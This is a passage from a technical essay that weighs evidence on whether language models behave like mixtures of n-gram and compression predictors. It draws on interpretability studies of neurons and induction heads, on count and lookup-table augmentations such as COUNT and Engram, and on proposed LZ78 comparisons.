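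The mask search can also find a bigram model when only the embeddings are trained. Chang and Bergen randomized all of Pythia's other weights and searched again with no penalty on size. The correlation was 0.986, against 0.987 for the trained network. Much of the bigram information must therefore be in the embeddings, which have around 200 million parameters and were not masked. Chang and Bergen do not claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction on the way to its final one.

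Their better evidence comes from a different search, which looked for a tiny subnetwork that best preserved Pythia's own predictions and made no use of bigrams. The resulting subnetwork kept 0.93% of the weights, including 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times as much as expected by chance.

### Neurons for particular tokens

A neuron is one unit in the middle of a feed-forward network. When active, it adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to particular tokens and almost nothing else, whatever the context. The largest OPT model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 of them. Most respond to several forms of one word. One neuron, for example, detects "school", "School" and "schools", and raises the scores of "girl", "boy"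 and "district", much like a row in a bigram table. Other neurons detect particular sequences of two or three tokens.

In the largest model, the neurons in any one layer detected at most about 1,500 different tokens, but the layers together detected more than 10,000, because each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble of many small predictors working side by side, which is the structure we would expect in a mixture.

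The same neurons have a second effect that fits the mixture explanation less well. More than 80% of them lower the score of the token that activates them. That token's embedding is still in the running sum, so these neurons are probably removing it to make room for information about the next token. If so, they change a sum that other parts of the model also use, as well as contributing to the prediction.

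Token detectors are also rare. The largest OPT model has more than two million neurons, and the study looked for detectors only in the first half of its layers.

### Matching by token and by meaning

Removing induction heads can ruin a model's ability to use repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial sequences no better than chance without any induction heads. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stopped detecting target patterns when more than three of its strongest induction heads were removed.

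These tests used artificial patterns. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads matter less than function-vector heads for tasks such as giving a word's antonym after ten examples. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task from the examples to the place where the model answers. The two kinds of head behave somewhat similarly, and a few heads do both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion parameters fell about as little as when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly.

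Induction heads mattered more than heads that represent a task, such as "give the antonym", for how far the loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, although the difference was smaller in larger models. This measure is closer to the mixture claim, which is about log loss. The heads that represent a task do not match contexts in any way that a compressor does, but many of them had behaved like induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to match contexts may help a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

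How much a model relies on matching also depends on its training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter transformer with one that started shallow and grew by copying blocks of its own layers, both trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The grown model was worse at predicting the first tokens of a document but better after about the thousandth. Removing induction heads also harmed its predictions later in a document more than it harmed the ordinary model's. Many of the grown model's strong induction heads descended from heads that had appeared before the copying.

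*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that large models have two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the last token of a multi-token word and copy the whole word's meaning. For example, when a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which is split into "window", "p" and "ane", a token head attends to "window" in the earlier mention, while a concept head attends to "ane".

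The researchers removed each kind from Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, and gave it lists of words to process:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copy English words | unaffected | unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | still works | much worse |

Without its 32 strongest token heads, the model paraphrased sentences when it should have copied them. Llama 3 did the same with code. When asked to copy a loop, it wrote a different line of code that produced the same list. The results for Pythia were less clear.

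I consider this the best internal evidence for a mixture because two routes run in parallel, and removing either one leaves the other's tasks largely intact. However, only the token route resembles a compressor's match model. The concept route can translate the French "pommes de terre" as "potatoes" even if "potatoes" has not appeared in the text. This requires a representation of meaning, which earlier layers have to build.

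### How much n-gram information a probe can recover

The log-probability of a token splits exactly into the contributions of each additional token of context:

log p(x_t | all earlier tokens) = log p(x_t) + PMI(x_t; x_{t−1}) + PMI(x_t; x_{t−2} | x_{t−1}) + …

The first term is the unigram log-probability, which depends only on how common the token is. Each PMI (pointwise mutual information) term is the change in log-probability from looking one token further back. For example,

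PMI(x_t; x_{t−2} | x_{t−1}) = log p(x_t | x_{t−2}, x_{t−1}) − log p(x_t | x_{t−1}).

Each term subtracts the log-probability that the previous terms had reached and adds a better-informed one. Everything cancels except the last log-probability, which uses the whole context. With invented figures for two tokens that might follow "pinch of", in bits:

| Token | Unigram | Change from "of" | Change from "pinch" | Total | Probability |
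|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | −13 | +3 | +8 | −2 | 1/4 |
| the | −4 | +2 | −4 | −6 | 1/64 |

The split is useful because it separates quantities that are usually mixed together. For example, a probe that detected only token frequencies would still predict trigram log-probabilities fairly well, because token frequency is part of them. The split holds for any set of probabilities, so it is not evidence that a model computes its predictions this way.

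Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes to recover each quantity from two Pythia models. They tested the probes on n-grams that had not appeared in the probes' training data. The table gives R² at the best layer:

| Quantity | Pythia 1B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram log-probability | 0.886 | 0.890 |
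| Bigram log-probability | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| What the bigram adds | 0.625 | 0.644 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.764 | 0.758 |
| What the trigram adds | 0.179 | 0.157 |

A linear probe recovers the full trigram log-probability easily, but it recovers little of what the third token adds beyond the shorter contexts. The results for the larger model are hardly better than for the smaller one. If Pythia stored its predictions as a simple sum of n-gram terms, the values in the last row should have been much higher.

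But a low score doesn't show that the model doesn't use trigram statistics. Wang and colleagues did not smooth their counts, which came from WikiText, a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles. Many three-token sequences are rare in it, so their measured PMI is partly noise that no probe could recover. The probes also appear to read the network's state at the token whose probability they are estimating. By then that token is part of the input, and encoding how predictable it was may do little to help the model predict the next one.

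The high unigram score needs equally careful interpretation. Pythia 1B's predictions were closest to plain token frequencies at step 128 of training and then moved away from them, but the probes could still recover those frequencies at the end of training.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers turned to substitute features because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related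 jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Those percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that is one job or three is partly a matter of taste. The essay says its figures are only a rough guide.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 raises the score of "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something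 related to the fact.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tested a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen networks raised the loss by only 2.9%. However, the current cmix trails nncp by just 0.9%, so an approximation this rough could miss the whole difference between two good predictors.

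inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models need more neurons to stay within the same 2.9%, though these are a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number per token rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two other sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

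If Cammarata is right, decomposing a model becomes much easier. Researchers could sort the model's own neurons by function, remove one group at a time and measure the change in log loss, without the risk that a substitute for those neurons distorts the result. This could show how much of the model's success comes from neurons for short n-grams. But even if every neuron had a single function, the model would not necessarily be a mixture, because it could combine the neurons' outputs in some way other than averaging. A strict mixture also requires a short combining rule, and a description that needs 286,000 neurons for each token is much more complex than that.

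### Planning a rhyme and chaining facts

The clearest examples of composition come from attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

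A count-based predictor could get the original answer right, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" must often occur near each other, but it could not explain the effect of the swap. The swap changed only the intermediate result and left Dallas in the prompt, so the later step must have been using that result as its input. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. An associative shortcut and a two-step chain therefore both contributed to the same answer, which suggests that mixture and composition can work together in a single prediction.

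The finding also qualifies Zhang and Chen's experiments, in which ordinary transformers almost never combined facts about entities that had appeared only separately in training. A much larger model can evidently chain some facts internally, though Dallas and Austin are far more familiar than the entities in those experiments.

A different kind of example comes from a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the finished line ended in "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a line ending in "habit". When features for "green" were inserted, it wrote a line that led up to "green" instead.

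Matching and blending give probabilities for the next token, but neither stores a word for use several tokens later. The word planned for the end of the line also influenced the words before it, because they had to lead up to it sensibly. The character count that Claude uses to predict line breaks is a similar case.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method behind these graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are among the successes. The graphs describe a substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly, although interventions on the real model make these two examples fairly convincing. Rhymes and two-step questions are also rare in ordinary text. The examples show that composition happens, but not how many bits it saves.

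### Arithmetic with many partial rules

Arithmetic falls between the two cases. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked for the neurons that language models use to answer short sums, and found a collection that each follow a simple rule. For example, a neuron might respond when one of the numbers falls within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single rule gives the answer, but together they explain most of the models' accuracy. The researchers did not find a procedure like the one children learn, which carries digits from column to column.

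Anthropic's graphs show a similar pattern when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that its last digit is 5, which leaves 95 as the only number that fits both.

This is a mixture in the sense that the model adds the rules' scores. Adding scores multiplies odds, as in PAQ, so weak rules can combine to give one answer a high probability. For example, if one rule multiplies the odds of every number from 88 to 97 by 10, and another does the same for every number ending in 5, the odds of 95 rise by a factor of 100, while the odds of any other number rise by at most a factor of 10.

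The rules differ from anything in PPM or PAQ. They depend on the size of a number or on its last digit, and they work even if the particular sum never occurred in training. Describing this as sharing between similar contexts would require defining "similar" as "has nearly the same sum", which already contains much of the arithmetic. The network also has to bring both numbers to the position where it predicts the answer before it can apply any rule. The evidence from arithmetic therefore supports the idea that models combine many simple predictors, but not that these are the predictors compressors use.

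### What current methods leave unexplained

The attribution graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can show what a head copied from an earlier position but not why it attended there. This limits their use in testing the mixture claim, because matching and much of the sharing between similar contexts are ways of selecting where to attend. Feucht and colleagues identified heads that attend based on meaning, but nobody has a compact rule that predicts where those heads will attend in new text.

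Researchers also cannot yet say how much each mechanism reduces a model's log loss. The effects measured by ablation don't add up to the total when parts depend on each other. In the earlier example where B needs A's output, removing A raises the loss by 3 and removing B raises it by 2, although together they reduce it by only 3. When either part can do the whole job, removing just one has no effect, so each appears to contribute nothing. The damage from removing Pythia's bigram weights also includes the failure of everything that depended on them, so it greatly overstates how much bigram statistics alone contribute.

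Chang and Bergen suggest starting with only the bigram subnetwork, adding one understood circuit at a time, and recording how much closer each addition brings the loss to the full model's. They have released their subnetworks for this purpose. An induction circuit would be an obvious first addition, but it may not work by itself, because in the full model it could depend on hundreds of other parts that nobody has identified.

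## What happens when counts and lookup tables are added to a transformer

Researchers can also test the mixture claim by giving a transformer n-gram statistics and measuring how much less training it needs. If a transformer with a table of counts reaches a given loss much sooner, an ordinary transformer was probably using part of its computation for the same statistics. Predictions that the table doesn't improve must depend on something else.

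A table may also improve predictions because the network never learned the statistics well, as seems to have been the case when infini-gram's counts improved GPT-J's predictions. Showing that a table takes over work the network was already doing therefore requires further evidence, such as early layers that behave differently or a shallower network that does equally well. The table should also contain only information that the network could have learned from its own training text.

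### Corpus counts as an extra input

In October 2026, Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Pang Wei Koh published *The COUNT*, which describes a transformer that receives corpus counts along with each token. Their system has a table of common contexts of several lengths. For each context, the table lists the most frequent next tokens and their Stupid Backoff scores. At every position, COUNT looks up the six longest contexts in the table that match the end of the text, takes eight next tokens from each, and computes

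f = (1/6) Σ_j Σ_k S(w_k | h_j) B[w_k].

Here h_j is the j-th longest matching context, w_k is its k-th continuation, S is the score, and B[w] is the list of numbers that the output layer uses to score token w. COUNT adds f to the current token's embedding before the first layer.

Suppose only two contexts match, and the output layer represents "salt" as (1, 0), "pepper" as (0.8, 0.2) and "the" as (0, 1). After "pinch of", "salt" scores 0.5 and "pepper" 0.1. After "of" alone, "the" scores 0.3 and "salt" 0.01. The weighted sum is (0.59, 0.32), and averaging over the two contexts gives f = (0.295, 0.16). The first layer therefore receives a rough hint that a seasoning comes next. A context that usually leads to "pepper" would produce a similar f, so COUNT also gives the network similar input for contexts with similar continuations.

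The researchers trained networks with 60 million to 1 billion parameters on 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. An ordinary transformer needed 46–89% more compute to match COUNT's loss on general text. That estimate excludes the compute for the lookups, but training with COUNT still ran at 93–98% of the normal speed.

These percentages make the counts look more important than they are, because loss falls so slowly with compute that matching even a small improvement takes much more compute. For example, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. At 1 billion parameters, COUNT helped as much as 57% more compute would have, which would reduce that part of the loss by only 6.5%.

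The benefit was smaller on 74 sets of test questions about subjects such as science, code and arithmetic. To encode the reference answers in as few bits per byte as COUNT on average, an ordinary transformer needed only 6–56% more compute. This is roughly what one would expect if answering depends on more than local statistics. For example, the answer to a sum depends on the numbers in the question, but the last few words before the answer may be the same for every sum. However, the average covers very different tasks and doesn't show which of them the counts failed to help.

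COUNT also tests only part of the mixture claim. Its largest table omits contexts that occurred fewer than 265 times, which include most of the long, rare matches that infini-gram relies on.

### Mixing counts in at the output

Magnusson and colleagues found that feeding counts in at the input worked better than combining count-based probabilities with the network's probabilities at the end. They tried both averaging and multiplying the two, with a weight of 0.1 on the counts. If a language model worked by adding up independent predictions, adding the counts at the end should also do well.

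They also trained a 190-million-parameter network with counts mixed into its output from the start. It did no better than an ordinary network with counts added only after training, even though it could have relied on the table for the easy predictions and specialized in the rest.

This is probably because later layers can correct an input. Counts for short contexts often favour the wrong word, and the network can use the rest of the text to discount them. No layers follow the output, so the researchers used only the longest matching context there. Chang and Bergen's ablations support this explanation, since removing Pythia's bigram weights damaged much more than just its bigram predictions. N-gram statistics seem to be more useful to a transformer as input to further computation than as a separate prediction combined with its output.

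The comparison is somewhat unfair to mixtures because the counts had nearly the same small weight in every context, whereas a compressor such as PAQ constantly adjusts its weights. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) is closer to PAQ. It combines a pretrained transformer of 135 million parameters with an n-gram model of orders 1 to 4 that learns from the file during compression.

Nacrith's mixer starts with a weight of 0.85 on the transformer and 0.15 on the n-gram model, and raises the weight of whichever model predicted the last token better. If the transformer gave that token a probability of 0.2 and the n-gram model gave it 0.6, the mixture gave it 0.17 + 0.09 = 0.26. Bayesian updating would then change the weights to 0.17/0.26 and 0.09/0.26, or about 0.65 and 0.35.

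This mixer matters less than a shortcut that skips the transformer and uses the n-gram prediction alone when the n-gram model's uncertainty is below 1.5 bits. The shortcut was meant to save time, but Tacconelli found that it is the main way the n-gram model improves compression. On highly compressible text, Nacrith skips the transformer for 30–70% of tokens. This rule is simple enough for a mixture in the strict sense.

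Another component keeps a correction for each token in the vocabulary. If the transformer repeatedly assigns too much probability to a token that is rare in the file, the correction gradually lowers it. Nacrith also saves space in a way unrelated to prediction, by using 24-bit instead of 16-bit precision in its arithmetic coder. The coder must reserve a small slice of its interval for each of the 49,152 possible tokens. At 16-bit precision, these minimum slices take up 75% of the interval, which can add about 2 bits per token. At 24-bit precision, they add about 0.004 bits.

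Nacrith compresses the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file to 0.939 bits per byte, compared with about 1.17 for cmix. But Nacrith's figure doesn't count its transformer weights, which take up about 500 megabytes, five times the size of the text it compresses.

The n-gram model can also use more of the preceding text than the transformer. The transformer's context holds at most 2,048 tokens, while the counts go back to the start of the section that Nacrith is compressing, so a confident count may reflect a phrase that is no longer in the transformer's context. The shortcut's success is good evidence that counts complement a small transformer with a short context, but much weaker evidence about whether a large transformer matches phrases badly.

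### Engram's lookup tables

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Engram, a lookup system from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. Its tables hold lists of numbers that the network learns during training, rather than counts as in COUNT. The last two or three tokens determine which lists Engram retrieves.

A separate entry for every possible three-token phrase would take far too much space, so Engram uses hashing, a fixed calculation that turns each phrase into a row number. Unrelated phrases sometimes get the same row. Engram therefore looks up each phrase in eight tables with different calculations, and two phrases that collide in one table will usually have separate rows in the others. It joins the retrieved lists together and computes from them a key k and a value v. The network then adds αv to its residual stream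 after a little further processing, with

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d).

Here h is the network's current internal state, d is its length, norm rescales a list to a standard size, and σ is the squash function from PAQ's mixer. The score inside the brackets is higher when the state and the key match better. A score of 2 makes the gate α 0.88, while a score of −2 makes it 0.12, which nearly shuts off the lookup.

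The gate resembles a mixing weight set by context, but it isn't clearly a simple rule, because h may already contain the results of many layers of attention and feed-forward computation. The term αv also doesn't give probabilities for the next token, and its effect on the prediction depends on later layers.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. One has 72 experts (small feed-forward networks) in each layer. The other has 55 and uses the freed parameters for Engram tables, which hold 5.7 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

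| Measure | 72 experts | 55 experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| PopQA, factual questions | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| BBH, varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Validation loss falls by only 0.7%. Surprisingly, the largest reported gain is on reasoning problems, while the two tests of plain factual recall gain least. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the lookup tables free the rest of the network for harder tasks. That may be right, but individual benchmark scores are noisy, and COUNT showed a different pattern, helping more with general text than with test answers.

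In smaller experiments with the total number of parameters fixed at about 10 billion, the loss was 1.7248 when all the inactive parameters belonged to experts, and 1.7109 when about a fifth of them went to Engram's lookup tables. With 60% of them in Engram, the model did about as well as with experts only, but beyond that the loss got worse. This supports a limited version of the mixture claim, in which lookup tables can handle a substantial part of prediction but not most of it.

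### What early layers no longer have to do

An ordinary transformer seems to assemble familiar phrases over several layers. In an earlier study that Cheng and colleagues cite, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented "Wales" as a country in its first layers, then as part of a royal title, and as Diana only in the sixth layer. A table entry for "Princess of Wales" could supply much of this information at once.

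To test whether Engram saves layers in this way, the researchers applied the model's output layer to the internal state after every earlier layer. This roughly shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions were closer to the final one in the model with Engram than in the model without it, especially near the start of the network. The researchers also compared how internal states were arranged in the two models. The fifth layer of the model with Engram was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it.

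This is the best evidence so far that a table can do work the network would otherwise do. But the layer comparison used only the last tokens of named entities, where phrase lookup should help most, so the seven-layer difference might be much smaller for verbs or punctuation. Closeness to the final prediction is also ambiguous, because a network can reach its final prediction in an earlier layer without having any more capacity for reasoning.

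The effect of placement gives some further support. In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best in the second layer, where it lowered the loss from 1.808 to 1.770. It helped less in deeper layers. The researchers suggest that the module has to come early enough to save work, but after one round of attention has given the gate some context.

### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues also disabled the tables in the finished model. It kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage. It evidently relies on Engram for facts and on attention for using the text in its context.

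This doesn't mean that an ordinary transformer stores most of its facts in something like an n-gram table. On TriviaQA, the model with Engram scored 50.7, which fell to about 15 (29% of the original score) when the tables were removed. The model trained without Engram scored 48.8. Since adding the tables raised the score by only about 2 points but removing them lowered it by about 36, training must have moved facts into the tables that the rest of the network could have learned. The researchers also caution that the network never trained without its tables, so removing them may disrupt other computations.

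### Learned keys and borrowed embeddings

Engram uses exact phrases as keys, ignoring only minor differences such as capitalization. *Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with keys that the network learns. Lngram turns each internal state into groups of four bits, treats each group as a symbol, and looks up sequences of two or three symbols. Two differently worded phrases can then retrieve the same entry if the network represents them similarly, so Lngram allows more sharing between contexts than Engram does.

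Models with 2 billion parameters averaged 51.5% on five tests with neither system, 52.3% with Engram and 52.9% with Lngram. The ranking fits the idea that lookup works better when similar contexts can share entries, but the difference between Engram and Lngram is small.

Zheng and colleagues also tested more directly whether lookup saves depth, by removing one of the network's 24 layers. The 23-layer model with Lngram averaged 52.1%, ahead of the full-depth model without it, but did worse than that model on two of the five tests, MMLU and PIQA. The MMLU result is not very informative, because all these models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among its four choices. The experiment suggests that a table can replace a layer in a small model, although Lngram uses learned keys and so isn't a plain n-gram table.

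*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that needs no extra data, parameters or training. The method averages a model's existing embeddings for the last two tokens and for the last three. It then adds each average to the internal state in a few layers, giving it more weight when it is similar to that state and none when they point in opposite directions. This raised the average score on ten tests by 1.0 to 1.7 percentage points across six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On PopQA, the gain was at most 0.3 points.

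Since NGM adds no new facts, its gains cannot come from extra training text or storage. They are not evidence about n-gram statistics either, because an average of the embeddings for "pinch" and "of" contains no record of what usually follows. The gains may also be partly noise. Each NGM score is the average of three runs with random sampling, but the scores without NGM have no reported spread. The largest gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is about 13 of 198 questions. A useful control would add embeddings from randomly chosen tokens and check whether the scores still rise.

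### Other explanations for the gains

COUNT's table is built from the full Dolma 3 collection of about 6 trillion tokens, while the 1-billion-parameter network it helps was trained on at most 51 billion. Some of the benefit must therefore come from information that was not in the network's training data. A table that counted only the network's training tokens would remove this advantage.

Magnusson and colleagues also showed that COUNT can use its table as a source of new information. After training, they blended counts from mathematical, medical or legal text into the table, with a weight of one quarter. The model's loss on the relevant test answers fell in all three fields, although the medical results were mixed. The network had learned to read the table, so it could use counts from text that it had never processed.

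Engram and Lngram avoid this problem because they learn their tables from the same text as the rest of the network, and the comparisons keep total parameter counts about equal. But a good result may still show only that tables store information efficiently. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated the keys, which are short phrases, from the content stored under them. They ran a much larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on millions of common phrases and saved its internal states as table entries for a small model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on nine tests was 52.0% without a table, 52.4% with ordinary Engram and 53.9% with the larger model's entries. Most of the improvement came from the knowledge in those entries, which the phrases served only to locate.

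It is also unclear whether the gains last as models grow. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared its own version of Engram with ordinary transformers. At 340 million parameters, Engram lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 23.19 to 22.29, a saving of 0.06 bits per token. At 1 billion parameters, the benefit disappeared, with perplexity going from 15.57 to 15.60. The test may have put Engram at a disadvantage. By default, *FactorEngram* inserted tables in layers 10 and 12 of the smaller network, where its own design worked best, while the original Engram experiments had found the second layer best.

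The disagreement about where to place tables matters for the mixture claim. If tables work best near the input, they probably replace some of the work early layers do to combine tokens into phrases. If they work best halfway through the network, they may add information that the network can use only after processing the context.

Larger models usually train for longer too. On the four tests that Zheng and colleagues used at both training lengths, Lngram's average advantage at 2 billion parameters was 1.5 points after 35 billion tokens and 0.5 points after 140 billion. With more text, the ordinary network apparently learned much of what the table had supplied. This fits the idea that transformers learn local patterns by themselves. It also means that small, briefly trained networks are a poor guide to how much a finished model would gain. The advantage was 1.0 points, rather than 0.5, in a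 model with 8 billion parameters, but that was on six tests and after only 35 billion tokens.

Developers of larger models evidently consider the tables worth using. Yang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses Engram, and Qu and colleagues describe a similar system in Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Even a small improvement in predictions could explain this choice, because the tables can be kept in ordinary computer memory with little loss of speed. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a table with 100 billion parameters stored this way slowed text generation by less than 3%.

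## Tests that could decide the question

Most experiments so far have examined one mechanism at a time, in small models or on artificial text. Four larger tests would address the mixture claim more directly, but nobody seems to have run any of them in full.

### A Lempel-Ziv compressor as large as a language model

Shalizi's proposed experiment uses LZ78, a compression method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1978. It cuts a text into phrases, each the shortest stretch not yet in its dictionary, so every new phrase is an old phrase plus one character. For example, it cuts "abracadabra" into a, b, r, ac, ad, ab, ra.

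The dictionary can also make predictions, as Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona (2011), in *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models*, explain. With an alphabet of A letters, each possible next letter gets the weight

1 + (A − 1)N,

where N is the number of phrases that begin with the current partial phrase followed by that letter. If the alphabet has only the five letters in "abracadabra", the weights at the start of a new phrase are 17 for a, 9 for r, 5 for b, and 1 each for c and d. They add up to 33, so the program gives "c" a probability of 1/33 as the twelfth letter, at a cost of 5 bits. PPM gave it 1/2, because "c" had followed the earlier "ra". LZ78 misses this for two reasons. It drops its context whenever a phrase ends, and it never counted "rac", which was split between two phrases.

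In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, Shalizi proposes giving such a program the same memory and training text as a large model. He predicts comparable perplexity but is more interested in how a chatbot would behave if the program replaced its neural network. A critic of the mixture claim would expect much higher perplexity and text that becomes incoherent within a sentence or two.

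The critic is probably right about the loss. Begleiter and colleagues had six predictors learn from the first half of each file in the Calgary corpus and then predict the second half without further learning. LZ78 had the highest average loss. The table gives four of the results in bits per character:

| Predictor | Average of 18 files | Longest file, a novel |
|---|---|---|
| Context tree weighting | 3.02 | 2.20 |
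| PPM | 3.03 | 2.27 |
| LZ78 with overlapping phrases | 3.20 | 2.57 |
| LZ78 | 3.76 | 3.30 |

LZ78's guarantee applies only in the limit of unlimited text, and the method approaches that limit very slowly. Louchard and Szpankowski (1997) proved that, for text whose characters are independent, the average excess over the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the length of the text. Begleiter and colleagues cite a bound of the same form for Markov sources. If English behaves similarly, going from one gigabyte to 20 terabytes, roughly the size of infini-gram's 5 trillion tokens, would remove only a third of the excess, and removing half would take a billion gigabytes.

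LZMA2, a related compressor that can look back almost without limit, gives a rough idea of the likely result. Delétang and colleagues used it to compress the Wikipedia gigabyte to 1.84 bits per byte. If the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits per byte, removing a third of the excess over that minimum would leave about 1.4. The transformer nncp reached 0.858 bits per byte after learning only from that gigabyte.

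The phrases would also be short. Sagan and Weissman (2024) proved in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments* that the loss per character approaches (C log₂ C)/n, where C is the number of phrases and n is the number of characters. At 1.4 bits per byte, 20 terabytes would produce about 700 billion phrases averaging 28 characters. LZ78 predicts only from the phrase it is reading, but Scheibner and colleagues found that language models benefit from text thousands of characters back.

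The dictionary would also take up far more memory than the language model. At 8 bytes each, its 700 billion phrases would fill 5.6 terabytes, while a model with 70 billion two-byte parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. A dictionary limited to 140 gigabytes would be full after about 2% of the text, so the experiment can't give it both the same memory and the same training text as the language model.

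Nobody appears to have tried it at close to this scale. In a note from December 2024, Shalizi called Delétang and colleagues' study the closest he had seen, but the gzip they used could refer back to only the previous 32 kilobytes. nathanrs's *gzipt* uses ordinary gzip to generate imitation Shakespeare, with lines such as "Though all at once canq".

Sagan and Weissman's generator is closer in method. It learned from up to 500 megabytes of text, one character at a time. After six minutes of training on TinyStories, it wrote that "Anna and Ben felt sorry for the stars". Most of its phrases are plausible, but they don't form a story. Sagan and Weissman say that neural networks generally do better with the same amount of data, but expect a network limited to the same amount of computation to do worse than their generator.

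If the large LZ78 program matched a language model's loss, that would be very strong evidence for the construction version of the mixture claim. A failure would be weak evidence against it, because LZ78 doesn't blend contexts or share statistics between similar ones. A context mixer trained on the same text would be a fairer test of the claim. In *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms*, Ding, Gorle and colleagues (2025) suggest putting a better predictor, such as context tree weighting, inside each dictionary entry, but they leave this for later work.

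The choice between characters and tokens could also affect the outcome. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) reports that Lempel-Ziv compressors do better when the text is first converted to tokens, so a program that reads single characters would be at a disadvantage.

Behaviour should be compared separately from prediction, because a poor predictor can still be useful. In Begleiter and colleagues' experiments, the version of LZ78 with overlapping phrases classified proteins best, although PPM and context tree weighting predicted text and music better. Ding and colleagues describe an LZ78 classifier that equalled or beat a transformer with 117 million parameters on 25 of 28 genomic tasks. A chatbot comparison should use a language model without later training on human feedback, which Shalizi concedes would be harder to apply to a Lempel-Ziv program.

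### The share of bits

A mixture that falls short of a language model may still account for most of its success. One way to measure this is

share = (unigram loss − mixture loss) / (unigram loss − model loss),

where the unigram loss comes from predicting every token by its overall frequency. Suppose the unigram loss is 10 bits per token, the mixture's loss is 5.5 and the language model's is 3.5. The mixture saves 4.5 of the 6.5 bits that the model saves, so its share is 69%.

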